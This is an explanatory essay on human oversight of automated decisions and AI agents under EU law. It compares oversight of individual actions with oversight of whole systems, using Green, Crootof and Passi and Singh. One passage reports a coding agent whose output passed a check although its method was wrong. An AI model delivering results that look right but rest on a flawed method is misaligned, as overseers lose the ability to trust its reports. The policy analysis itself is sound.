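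Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, because the bank could say that a person had made the decision and SCHUFA could say that it had made none.

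Data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in several cases. These rules come closer to a test of real oversight than anything in Article 14, but they apply only to decisions that seriously affect a person.

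The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, requires human oversight of both the system and individual decisions. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect the people who work through it, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of significant decisions.

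One of the European Commission's examples shows how the Directive differs from the AI Act. An online tutoring platform calculates a performance score for each self-employed teacher. If the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the system suspends the account for a month, and if the ratings remain low it closes the account permanently. This system is high-risk under the AI Act, so someone must be able to monitor it and reverse a suspension, whereas the Directive would require a person to make each decision to suspend.

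However, a directive generally binds private companies only through national legislation, and most countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to court, but until national law changes, a German tutor who loses her account because of a score will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

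### No number of agents per overseer

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many systems one person may oversee. The only number of people either article specifies is the two who must verify a biometric match. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have sufficient human resources for oversight, but it does not set a number either.

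The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, so they don't fill the gap. The Commission has promised separate guidance on how to comply. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14, but a national guideline could not set a limit for the whole EU.

Technical standards might still contain a ratio, or at least a method for working one out. Providers that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The others were still in development. Laux said on the podcast, recorded before the Omnibus became law, that the international standards body ISO was also writing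 a standard on human oversight and was far from finishing it.

A single number of agents per overseer would probably be a poor rule, because 50 agents that each act once a day are easier to supervise than two that act every second. But an authority could reasonably ask the retailer why it chose 50, and there is currently no official method for the retailer to justify that number or for the authority to check it.

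### The fleet as recruiter and as programmer

Suppose the retailer moves its 50 agents to hiring. They read 6,000 applications for seasonal warehouse jobs, score them, invite 600 people to interviews and reject the other 5,400. At 600 decisions an hour, this takes ten hours. From 2 December 2027 the fleet would be high-risk, so the supervisor would need to understand the scoring, watch for anomalies and be able to reverse a rejection or stop the whole process. The retailer would also have to tell applicants it was using the system. The retailer could probably meet these requirements without anyone reading most of the applications.

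The overseer would still need judgement to interpret the figures on her screen. Laux gave an example on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. A developer sets a fairness threshold that requires the less successful group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but an overseer or her boss may well feel that three women to four men is fair enough. In a large fleet, she would face such questions about whole batches of applicants.

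The GDPR is more demanding here, and it already applies. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. If reviewing a rejection properly takes ten minutes, reviewing all 5,400 takes 900 hours. If the retailer had the supervisor confirm them in batches instead, data protection authorities would probably regard that as token involvement. If an outside company did the scoring and the retailer almost always followed it, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the scoring company would be making automated decisions too.

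The retailer might instead rely on the contract exception. Under the authorities' 2018 guidance, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but it is uncertain whether 6,000 is enough. If the exception applies and 5% of rejected applicants ask for human intervention, the retailer has 270 cases to review, which would take 45 hours. That is a twentieth of the time needed to review every rejection, but it protects only applicants who know to ask.

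Now suppose the same 50 agents write code for the retailer's website. Writing software is not on the Annex III list, so the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply, even if one agent could delete the customer database. The GDPR still requires the retailer to keep customers' data secure, but Article 22 would rarely apply to a software change. The oversight duties would apply if the agents served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, which is on the list. The fleet could also become high-risk by allocating tasks to the retailer's human programmers according to how quickly they answer messages. The European Commission classes a similar system for sharing out work in a law firm as high-risk.

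## The case for a person approving individual actions

EU law rarely requires a person to approve an agent's individual actions, but some lawyers and philosophers think that a person often should. They argue that a person can catch errors in context, that some actions are irreversible, that people deserve a human decision on matters that seriously affect them, and that approvals keep automation to a pace that institutions can absorb. Each argument supports approval for a different set of actions, and the approver would have to do much more under some arguments than under others.

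In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide, partly because they disagree with one another. They define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. This definition fits an approver better than it fits a supervisor watching a screen of alerts.

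### Catching errors in context

Suppose one of the retailer's agents proposes to refuse a refund because the courier recorded the parcel as delivered. The supervisor opens the customer's file and learns from a message there that the courier left the parcel at an address the customer moved out of in May. The rule doesn't fit this case, even though the agent applied it correctly.

Crootof and colleagues call this kind of intervention situational correction. Their example is a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. The estimate may be right for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a transfusion. A doctor who knows this can adjust the estimate.

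People can also correct false outputs. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. Without human involvement, the system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that claimants often didn't check. If they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

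At those rates, 930 of every 1,000 accusations would be wrong without a reviewer and 440 with one. But this wasn't an experiment, so the reviewers may have had clearer cases, and 440 false accusations of fraud is still a terrible result. Michigan is good evidence against letting that system run alone, but much weaker evidence that adding a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable.

### Checking before an irreversible act

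If the retailer can undo an action, checking it afterwards works nearly as well as checking it beforehand. A supervisor who finds that an agent refunded 840 euros instead of 84 can ask for the difference back, though some customers will refuse. But if the agent emails a customer's medical details to the wrong supplier, she can't undo the disclosure.

A person on the loop can stop an action only while it is in progress, so monitoring is a poor substitute for approval of emails, deletions and other actions that take effect almost at once. An approval gate holds the action until someone approves it. If the approver is ill, busy or unsure, nothing happens, which is safer when nobody can reverse a mistake, unless the action is urgent.

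Crootof and colleagues suggest that people may object less to leaving humans out of a decision when someone can correct the results later. Regulators were able to reset the market after the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Exchanges now have tripwires that stop trading when algorithms behave unusually. A leak of medical details can't be reversed in the same way.

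How reversible an action is depends partly on how the organisation has set up its systems. If the retailer held outgoing emails for ten minutes or kept deleted accounts for 30 days, it would need approval for fewer actions. The case for approval would still apply to the actions that remained irreversible.

### Reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise

The third argument would still apply if software made fewer mistakes than people. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* links the preference for human decision-makers to hierarchy. Someone who decides another person's fate stands above them in some sense, and giving a machine that power may suggest that it ranks above the person. This preference alone does not establish a right, and philosophers have tried to explain why anyone should have to honour it.

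Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, considers a proposal to replace appeal judges with AI. He thinks courts owe litigants a legal justification as well as a correct result. The litigant should be able to understand and challenge the judge's reasons, and those reasons should be what actually led to the decision. Tasioulas describes a system that predicts the outcome of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Even if its predictions were always right, it would not be applying the law. If a second system then wrote a legal justification, the litigant would receive reasons that had played no part in the decision.

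A judge can also take responsibility for a ruling and answer for it, and Tasioulas thinks that even the losing side has reason to value this. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would prefer an algorithm herself but found that offenders she worked with wanted a human judge, even though they knew a human might make more errors.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view, that only the result matters. He would accept an AI judge whose rulings persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as a human judge's do. Supporters of AI judges can add that people are still answerable, because they chose and designed the system and selected its training data. Tasioulas calls this a vitally important point, but he distinguishes answering for a system from answering for a specific decision, and he leaves open how much the second is worth. Much of the disagreement between action-level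 and system-level oversight is over how much it is worth to answer for a specific decision. For example, a manager can defend a fleet that wrongly refuses 2% of customers without explaining to any one of them why the retailer refused her.

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that someone sentenced to life in prison or denied cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for that particular life. Even when the AI is right, that person must endorse the judgement as their own rather than just pass on its output. She also doubts that a power to override is enough, because people under pressure to conform will rarely use it. She applies the argument only to some high-stakes decisions, especially those of doctors, judges and others who already have duties to the person affected, and she wants public debate to settle which ones.

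Some evidence suggests that the public cares about this too. In a 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite, people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The source of the data affected their judgement far more, though, so if an organisation buys its data from a broker, putting a human in charge may do little to make its decisions seem legitimate.

Legal rights to a human decision have a discouraging record. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines the version in Article 22 of the GDPR and concludes that it has failed on all counts, including accuracy and dignity. He prefers legal mechanisms that foster human agency to ones that protect human decisions. His conclusion doesn't refute Susienka, because a legal right can fail when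 lawmakers draft it badly, but it makes it harder to believe that requiring human approval would give people what she thinks they deserve.

### Slowing automation down

Crootof and colleagues point out that the slowness of human approval can be a benefit, though most companies regard it as a drawback. They call this the friction role. One example is the "I am not a robot" box, which makes a person slow a transaction down so that fraudulent software can't complete thousands of them. The researchers also imagine US regulators requiring a person to approve every share trade, which would remove much of the advantage of high-frequency trading.

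Requiring approval for each action slows a fleet of agents, which can help the people who deal with the consequences keep up. Suppose one in ten of the retailer's actions leads to a complaint and its complaints team can handle 20 an hour. At 600 actions an hour, 60 complaints arrive and the team falls 40 further behind every hour. If a supervisor approves 60 actions an hour, only six complaints arrive, even if she never refuses anything. Courts, regulators and appeal bodies also can't add staff as fast as a company can start new agents.

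This is a good argument for slowing the fleet, but a fairly weak one for having a person approve each action. A software limit of 60 actions an hour would have the same effect on the complaints team without the expense of a salary. Supporters might reply that a company can remove its own software limit in a minute, whereas hiring nine more approvers takes months. But a regulator could make the limit binding.

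### Which roles survive 600 approvals an hour

An agent with a human approver may perform worse than either would alone, because the person can slow the software down while the software's pace prevents her from thinking. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that the pair will combine the speed and consistency of software with the judgement of a person. The name comes from lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At", which go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The lists contain some truth, but they leave out how people and machines affect each other.

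Their examples include the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The bridge displays showed which station controlled the steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. A third helmsman would probably not have helped. Similarly, the mistakes the retailer's supervisor can correct depend on what her approval screen shows her.

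The nine roles that Crootof and colleagues describe hold up very differently when one supervisor approves all 600 actions, at six seconds each.

| Role | What the person is there to do | At six seconds an action |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are false, biased or wrong for the case | Mostly lost |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Partly kept, because she can stop approving |
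| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Lost wherever she hasn't considered the case |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Lost, unless any human involvement is enough |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Kept, but often unfairly |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Kept |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Kept, but weaker than with careful review |
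| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Kept |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Little time left for it |

The roles she can still perform best require little more than her presence, and they help customers least. She will still catch a refund of 84,000 euros, but she won't find the message about the old address, because opening the file takes longer than six seconds. She could miss bias even with a whole day for each case, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not the agents refuse one group of customers twice as often as another, and she would need totals to see the pattern.

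Giving reasons for a decision depends less directly on time. A supervisor may consider a simple case properly in 20 seconds, or spend an hour on a file and then approve the agent's proposal only because the agents are usually right. Any reasons she later gives for that approval are a rationalisation. If she considers 60 of 600 cases and approves the other 540 without considering them, only 60 customers have had a human decision, and being especially careful with those 60 doesn't make up for the rest.

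Crootof and colleagues note that a person needs insight into a decision to justify it, but not the power to change it. Tasioulas and Susienka would want her to have that power too. Without it, she is like a vehicle licensing official who can only say that the computer won't allow it.

Approval still leaves a person accountable, but in a way that should worry its supporters. It is fair to hold the supervisor responsible if she had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. With only six seconds, she is closer to what other scholars call a "liability sponge", somebody who takes the blame. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies can use such people as a legal shield and that liability should shift to those who design, test and govern the system.

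### Three actions by one agent

Whether each of the four arguments supports requiring approval depends on the action. Suppose an agent asks to delete the live database that a business runs on. Nobody is waiting for reasons, but a mistake could be irreversible and very expensive. Suppose also that one such request in 200 names the wrong database, that deleting it would lose the business 500,000 euros, and that a careful approver catches half of these mistakes. Each review then saves 1,250 euros on average, while a minute of the approver's time costs perhaps 50 cents. Good backups would reduce the saving, but they would have to be very good for the review to cost more than it saves.

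That calculation assumes a careful approver. If the deletion request arrives between two refund requests and she gives it the same six seconds, she may approve it before she notices what it is. The value of requiring her approval for the deletion therefore depends on how many trivial requests she also has to approve.

Suppose the agent works for a government office and proposes to refuse a claim for unemployment benefit. The office can reverse the refusal on appeal and pay the arrears, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. The argument from reasons is strongest here. Tasioulas writes about judges, but a benefits officer also applies the law to a person, who may urgently need the money. The officer should therefore know the claimant's circumstances, be free to grant the claim, and be able to explain a refusal.

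Hurried approvals could leave claimants worse off than the slower process they replaced, and the state could spend the time it saved on correcting mistakes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) cites a warning about Nevada's use of AI in benefit decisions: if employees rush and miss the system's errors, more claimants will appeal and the backlog may grow.

The last request is to rename a file. If one renaming in 200 is wrong and each mistake costs two euros to fix, an approver who catches half of the mistakes saves half a cent per request on average, but each review costs 50 cents of work. A mistake occasionally does more harm, for example when the payroll program looks for the file under its old name, but somebody can usually change the name back. None of the four arguments justifies human approval here, so requiring it for every action is hard to defend. Supporters of individual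 approval need some way to select the actions that matter.

### Fewer agents or more reviewers

The main objection to approval is that it becomes a formality at high volume. Supporters can agree that this happens and still think approval is necessary. They might say that if a hospital gave one surgeon 50 operations a day, nobody would conclude that surgery doesn't need surgeons. On this view, the retailer should run fewer agents or hire more reviewers until each action gets the attention it needs.

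If reviewing each action takes one minute, the retailer could keep one supervisor and cut its fleet from 50 agents to five, which would mean 540 fewer actions an hour. Or it could keep all 50 agents and employ ten reviewers at 30 euros an hour each. That would cost 300 euros an hour, or 600,000 euros over a working year of 2,000 hours.

That is far more than the 60,000 euros a single supervisor costs, but far less than the cost of doing the work by hand. If an employee would need five minutes for each action, 600 actions an hour would occupy 50 people. With agents and full review the retailer needs ten, so it saves 40 jobs, compared with 49 under a single supervisor. Some people would accept losing less than a fifth of the possible saving in return for a proper check.

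Requiring a person to approve each action reduces the time an agent can save, especially when most of the work is considering the case. If a benefits officer takes 45 minutes to decide a claim alone and 30 minutes to consider a refusal that an agent has prepared, the agent saves only a third of her time on each refusal. A government that has promised large savings will be tempted to cut the 30 minutes to five. If it keeps the 30 minutes but hires too few officers, claimants wait longer for their money.

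Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee better decisions. Ten people who each see a tenth of the actions may fail to notice that two agents have refunded the same customer. People also defer to software even when they have plenty of time. How many actions one person can properly review has to be measured, whatever the hiring budget.

Competition makes the remedy hard to sustain voluntarily, because a retailer with ten reviewers has to compete with one whose single supervisor clicks faster. Crootof and colleagues observe that when the law doesn't address human involvement, companies come under pressure to remove people wherever they think software is cheaper or more efficient. Supporters of approval therefore probably need a legal duty that applies to every competitor and covers the time or staff available for each decision. If the law required only that a person approve each action, a company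 could comply with one supervisor clicking every six seconds.

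## The case that oversight requirements legitimise faulty automation

One objection to oversight rules is that they don't protect customers if a company can comply by having one supervisor click every six seconds. Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people can't do what the rules ask of them, so the rules make bad software acceptable and let those who chose it blame whoever was supervising it. Green writes about governments, and by human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so he is criticising action-level oversight.

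### What 41 policies ask of people

Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child protection.

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does for government decisions that use facial recognition. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

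Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token person, and most high-stakes government algorithms already leave the final decision to a person. Many of these laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but that puts the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may not know they can ask.

Discretion helps only if people use it well. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations meant to make review "meaningful" can make people trust wrong advice more. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong advice affected people's judgement in simulated trials.

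Green also thinks the job itself makes little sense. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. European and British data protection authorities have warned that they may treat a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. But if an agent is right in 98 cases out of 100 and its supervisor overrides ten of the 100 decisions to prove her independence, at least eight of those overrides replace a correct decision with a wrong one. If the agent were right in only 60 cases, Green would want the agency to improve it or stop using it.

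Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. So people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, and Green says only that the "vast majority" of the evidence suggests they cannot.

### How a weak safeguard protects a bad tool

Green's next premise is that safeguards reassure people even when they don't work. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion, and required warnings to accompany the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

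Green finds this contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that can't change any. The Indiana Supreme Court had relied on judges' discretion in much the same way in *Malenchik v. State* in 2010. Green thinks the Wisconsin court should have asked whether the software was good enough to use in sentencing at all.

The last part of the argument is that human oversight lets vendors and officials blame the people who use a faulty system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have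 investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had more control over whether Detroit used such a system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash.

Agencies can also describe a tool differently to different audiences. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the results a "second opinion" that a human had to review.

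Green would object even to overseers who caught every error. He argues that they would make facial recognition more accurate without making police surveillance just, and that the greater accuracy would make it harder to argue that the technology should not be used at all. This objection depends on a political judgement. Someone who thinks it acceptable for the police to use facial recognition would see better overseers simply as an improvement.

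### Who would have to prove what

Green's remedy, institutional oversight, has two stages. An agency first has to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight of it. It then publishes the justification, and it can't use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has approved it.

Suppose a benefits office wants agents to prepare refusals of unemployment claims. It would have to show that this doesn't cross a "red line", meaning a use so objectionable that no degree of accuracy could justify it. Green includes facial recognition and predictive policing among such uses. The office would also have to assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is for this task. Trustworthiness requires tests of accuracy and fairness, and access to the code and training data.

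If refusals need a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone. If the decision follows fixed rules and the software is reliable, the software can do most or all of the work. Green warns that too much human involvement in these cases could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the software improves their decisions.

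If the office wants its officers to check the agents, it has to prove that the checks work. Green suggests laboratory experiments, usually with ordinary people first and then with the officers themselves. Suppose that, out of 100 test claims, officers alone decide 80 correctly, agents alone decide 85, and officers checking the agents decide 83. The officers do better with the agents' help, but the results are slightly worse than if the agents had worked unchecked. The office could defend the agents as an aid to the officers, but not the officers as a safeguard against the agents' errors. After launch, it would still have to monitor the arrangement, for example by checking whether officers override refusals more often for one racial group than for another.

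For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting before it votes. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take public comments and respond to them, as US federal agencies already do when they make regulations.

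None of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test people and algorithm together before using the algorithm, so the proposal would change a great deal, but it has two drawbacks. The office needn't prove that its existing process is fair, so claimants may have to endure a slow or biased process while researchers test its replacement. Agents also change faster than the risk scores Green had in mind. If a trial takes three months and the vendor replaces the model every four, the office will have current evidence for only one month in four, unless it can show that the old results still apply.

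Green designed institutional oversight for public bodies, but the retailer with 50 agents has no electorate to vote on its fleet. Its customers could still complain or leave.

### What one laboratory found about overseeing agents

Passi and Singh (2026) make a related argument about agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They are less pessimistic than Green about people, and think that agents will always need human oversight because failure is an ordinary part of how agents work. But they argue that AI companies leave this oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time. But the ability to stop an agent is of little use to people who can't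 tell when they should.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions. The overseer must know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail (*knowledge*), and see its intermediate steps as well as its results (*observation*). She must also be able to constrain the agent, for example by limiting its tools and data (*control*), and to pause it, redirect it or undo its work in time (*intervention*). The developers of the agents they observed had concentrated mostly on intervention, and sometimes on control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

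Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and the meetings they describe took place between October and December 2025. Biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could do routine research tasks in a way scientists would accept. In one task, the data came from videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all flies.

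The agent produced a tidy file with figures close enough to the right answer to pass, but it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

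Something similar could happen at the retailer. Suppose an agent has to compensate 40 customers according to how late their parcels were. It looks up one parcel that came three days late, works out that the customer should get 12 euros, and pays all 40 the same amount. If three days is close to the average delay, the total will look right to the manager even though most customers received too much or too little.

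Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices, each with its own difficulties:

- *Steering* means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory team argued about how much detail to include. With sparse instructions, the agent had to work out the method for itself and did slightly worse in a small trial. Detailed instructions cost more to run, and they could supply so much of the solution that the agent's success meant little.
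- *Real-time monitoring* means watching for signs of trouble during the work. In a task about how flies walk, Ryo looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. But the programming languages Python and MATLAB number items from zero and from one respectively, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.
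- *Post-hoc auditing* means reconstructing the work afterwards. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The fieldwork shows how an agent's mistake can get past a check of its output, but Passi and Singh don't measure how often overseers miss such mistakes. The fly example also counts against a strong version of Green's argument, because people did find the error. But they were experts who knew what the right answer should be, and they didn't have to review 600 actions an hour.

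Passi and Singh therefore recommend changing the conditions of oversight. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, provide clear controls with guidance on using them, and select information that suits the user and the task. Deployers should insist on access to logs and independent review before they adopt an agent. They should also decide who can halt it, revoke its credentials or order it to redo its work, and give those people enough time, training and authority. Individual users shouldn't carry the whole burden of oversight, so teams need ways to escalate problems and organisations need audits. Passi and Singh don't require deployers to prove in advance that these measures work, whereas that requirement is central to Green's proposal.

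### Does a human reviewer make people accept automation?

Green's argument combines three claims: oversight fails to catch errors, the presence of an overseer misleads the public, and agencies would not have adopted the tools without the oversight requirement. Experiments on overseers can test the first claim. One claim can be true without another, because an overseer may fail without misleading anyone, and the public may be wrong about a tool that the agency would have adopted anyway.

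There is fairly good evidence that a human reviewer makes automated decisions more acceptable. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin asked each participant to rate the legitimacy of decisions in 30 short scenarios. Either a group of people or a computer program decided which potholes to fix, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, which health services patients would receive, or whom to release on parole. The scenarios also varied in how likely errors were and how the decisions were governed. Putting a human in the loop made the algorithms seem more legitimate, even when significant errors were likely. The effect was greatest for parole, policing and healthcare, the kinds of decision that worry Green most.

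This supports Green's claim that oversight legitimises faulty tools, but only partly supports the claim that people are misled. Participants read about the errors in the scenarios. Some may have assumed the human would correct these errors, which would be the false sense of security Green describes. Others may have wanted a person to take responsibility whether or not the result improved, as some philosophers do, and that isn't a factual mistake.

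The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment in which 2,143 people in the UK chose between systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits. Human involvement made AI more acceptable, but cost and accuracy mattered more. If people knew that a human reviewer made the system less accurate, they might prefer a system without one.

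People who use an algorithm also seem to like being able to intervene. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 participants a prediction task and let them take advice from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. Participants were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm when they could adjust its recommendation than when they had to accept it. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst, so the option to adjust made the final decisions less accurate. This resembles the pattern Green fears, except that the participants were reassured by their own power to intervene, whereas a benefit claimant would have to rely on an official's.

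EU legislators hoped for an effect like this. The AI Act's stated purposes include promoting the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, oversight is meant to reduce the risks, which builds trust, which encourages organisations to adopt AI. If overseers don't reduce the risks, the public's trust is misplaced.

### Would agencies have adopted the tools anyway?

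The claim about adoption is the hardest to establish, and none of these experiments observed an agency deciding whether to buy a tool. *Loomis* is the best evidence for it, since the court made judges' discretion a condition of using COMPAS. But judges were already responsible for sentencing, so nobody had to add a human to make the software acceptable. The case shows that a court can find a human's presence reassuring, but not that Wisconsin would otherwise have given up risk scores.

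Some agencies have adopted bad tools without promising a reviewer, as Michigan did when it automated accusations of benefit fraud. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) reports that a 2020 survey found 157 uses of AI in US federal agencies, and that another survey two years later found more than 1,200 current and planned uses. Both surveys predate the White House budget office's 2024 policy on AI. The two counts aren't directly comparable, and many of the uses presumably don't involve decisions about individuals (NASA was among the heaviest users). Still, agencies evidently had reasons to adopt AI other than being able to promise a reviewer.

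Another difficulty is that, according to Green's own survey, most high-stakes government algorithms already left the final decision to a person. If so, a legal duty to include a person can't have changed much. Allegheny County defended its child-welfare tool by pointing to its workers' discretion, claiming that it had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects". An agency can make that argument whether or not a law requires the discretion.

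The effect of a requirement also depends on its cost. Suppose an agency expects a tool to save a million euros a year. Parliament is 40% likely to approve the tool without a reviewer and 70% likely to approve it with one. Parliament can't tell a careful reviewer from a token one.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of review | Saving if approved | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |
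| Token reviewer | €60,000 | €940,000 | €658,000 |
| Full review | €600,000 | €400,000 | €280,000 |

The agency does best with a token reviewer, and would choose one even if no law required it. A law that demanded full review would make the tool less attractive to the agency than it would be with no reviewer. So Green's argument is strongest against vague promises of oversight that cost the agency little, including voluntary ones, and much weaker against a requirement that forces the agency to pay for careful review. Repealing a vague duty might also achieve little, because the agency could keep making the same promise. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare the tools bought by similar agencies that did and did not become subject to an oversight duty.

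### What a weak duty still provides

Even a vague duty can be useful to somebody who wants to challenge a decision. If the law requires a person to approve each refusal and the retailer keeps a log, the log will show one approval every six seconds. The retailer would then find it hard to claim that the supervisor had considered each case. Without the duty, the retailer might have no such record, and the customer would have to argue about the quality of the software, which she can't inspect.

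The duty also gives her grounds for complaint, as Article 22 did for the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. That rule was easy to evade as written, but the court could still enforce it.

Green could answer that few people harmed by an algorithm have the time, money or knowledge to go to court, and that those who do may lose their home or income before a court corrects the decision. He could add that a named person gives an agency someone to blame. Passi and Singh share that concern, so they want deployers to give an overseer authority and resources along with the responsibility.

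A law could deal with part of the problem by requiring companies to name more than one responsible person. Green thinks overseers' accountability should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have done the job, though he doesn't want them to be completely immune. The law could therefore require the retailer to record who approved each refusal, which manager decided that one supervisor was enough for 50 agents, and what evidence that manager had. A customer who received a wrong refusal could then complain about the manager's decision as well as the supervisor's approval.

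## The case for regulating how organisations manage their systems

A law that holds a manager responsible for assigning one supervisor to 50 agents regulates how the retailer runs its fleet, not just what happens to each refund. Supporters of system-level oversight would make such duties the main part of the law. Food processors and chemical plants have had similar duties since the 1990s. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the approach and worked out when a regulator should use it.

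### Rules about planning, acting and results

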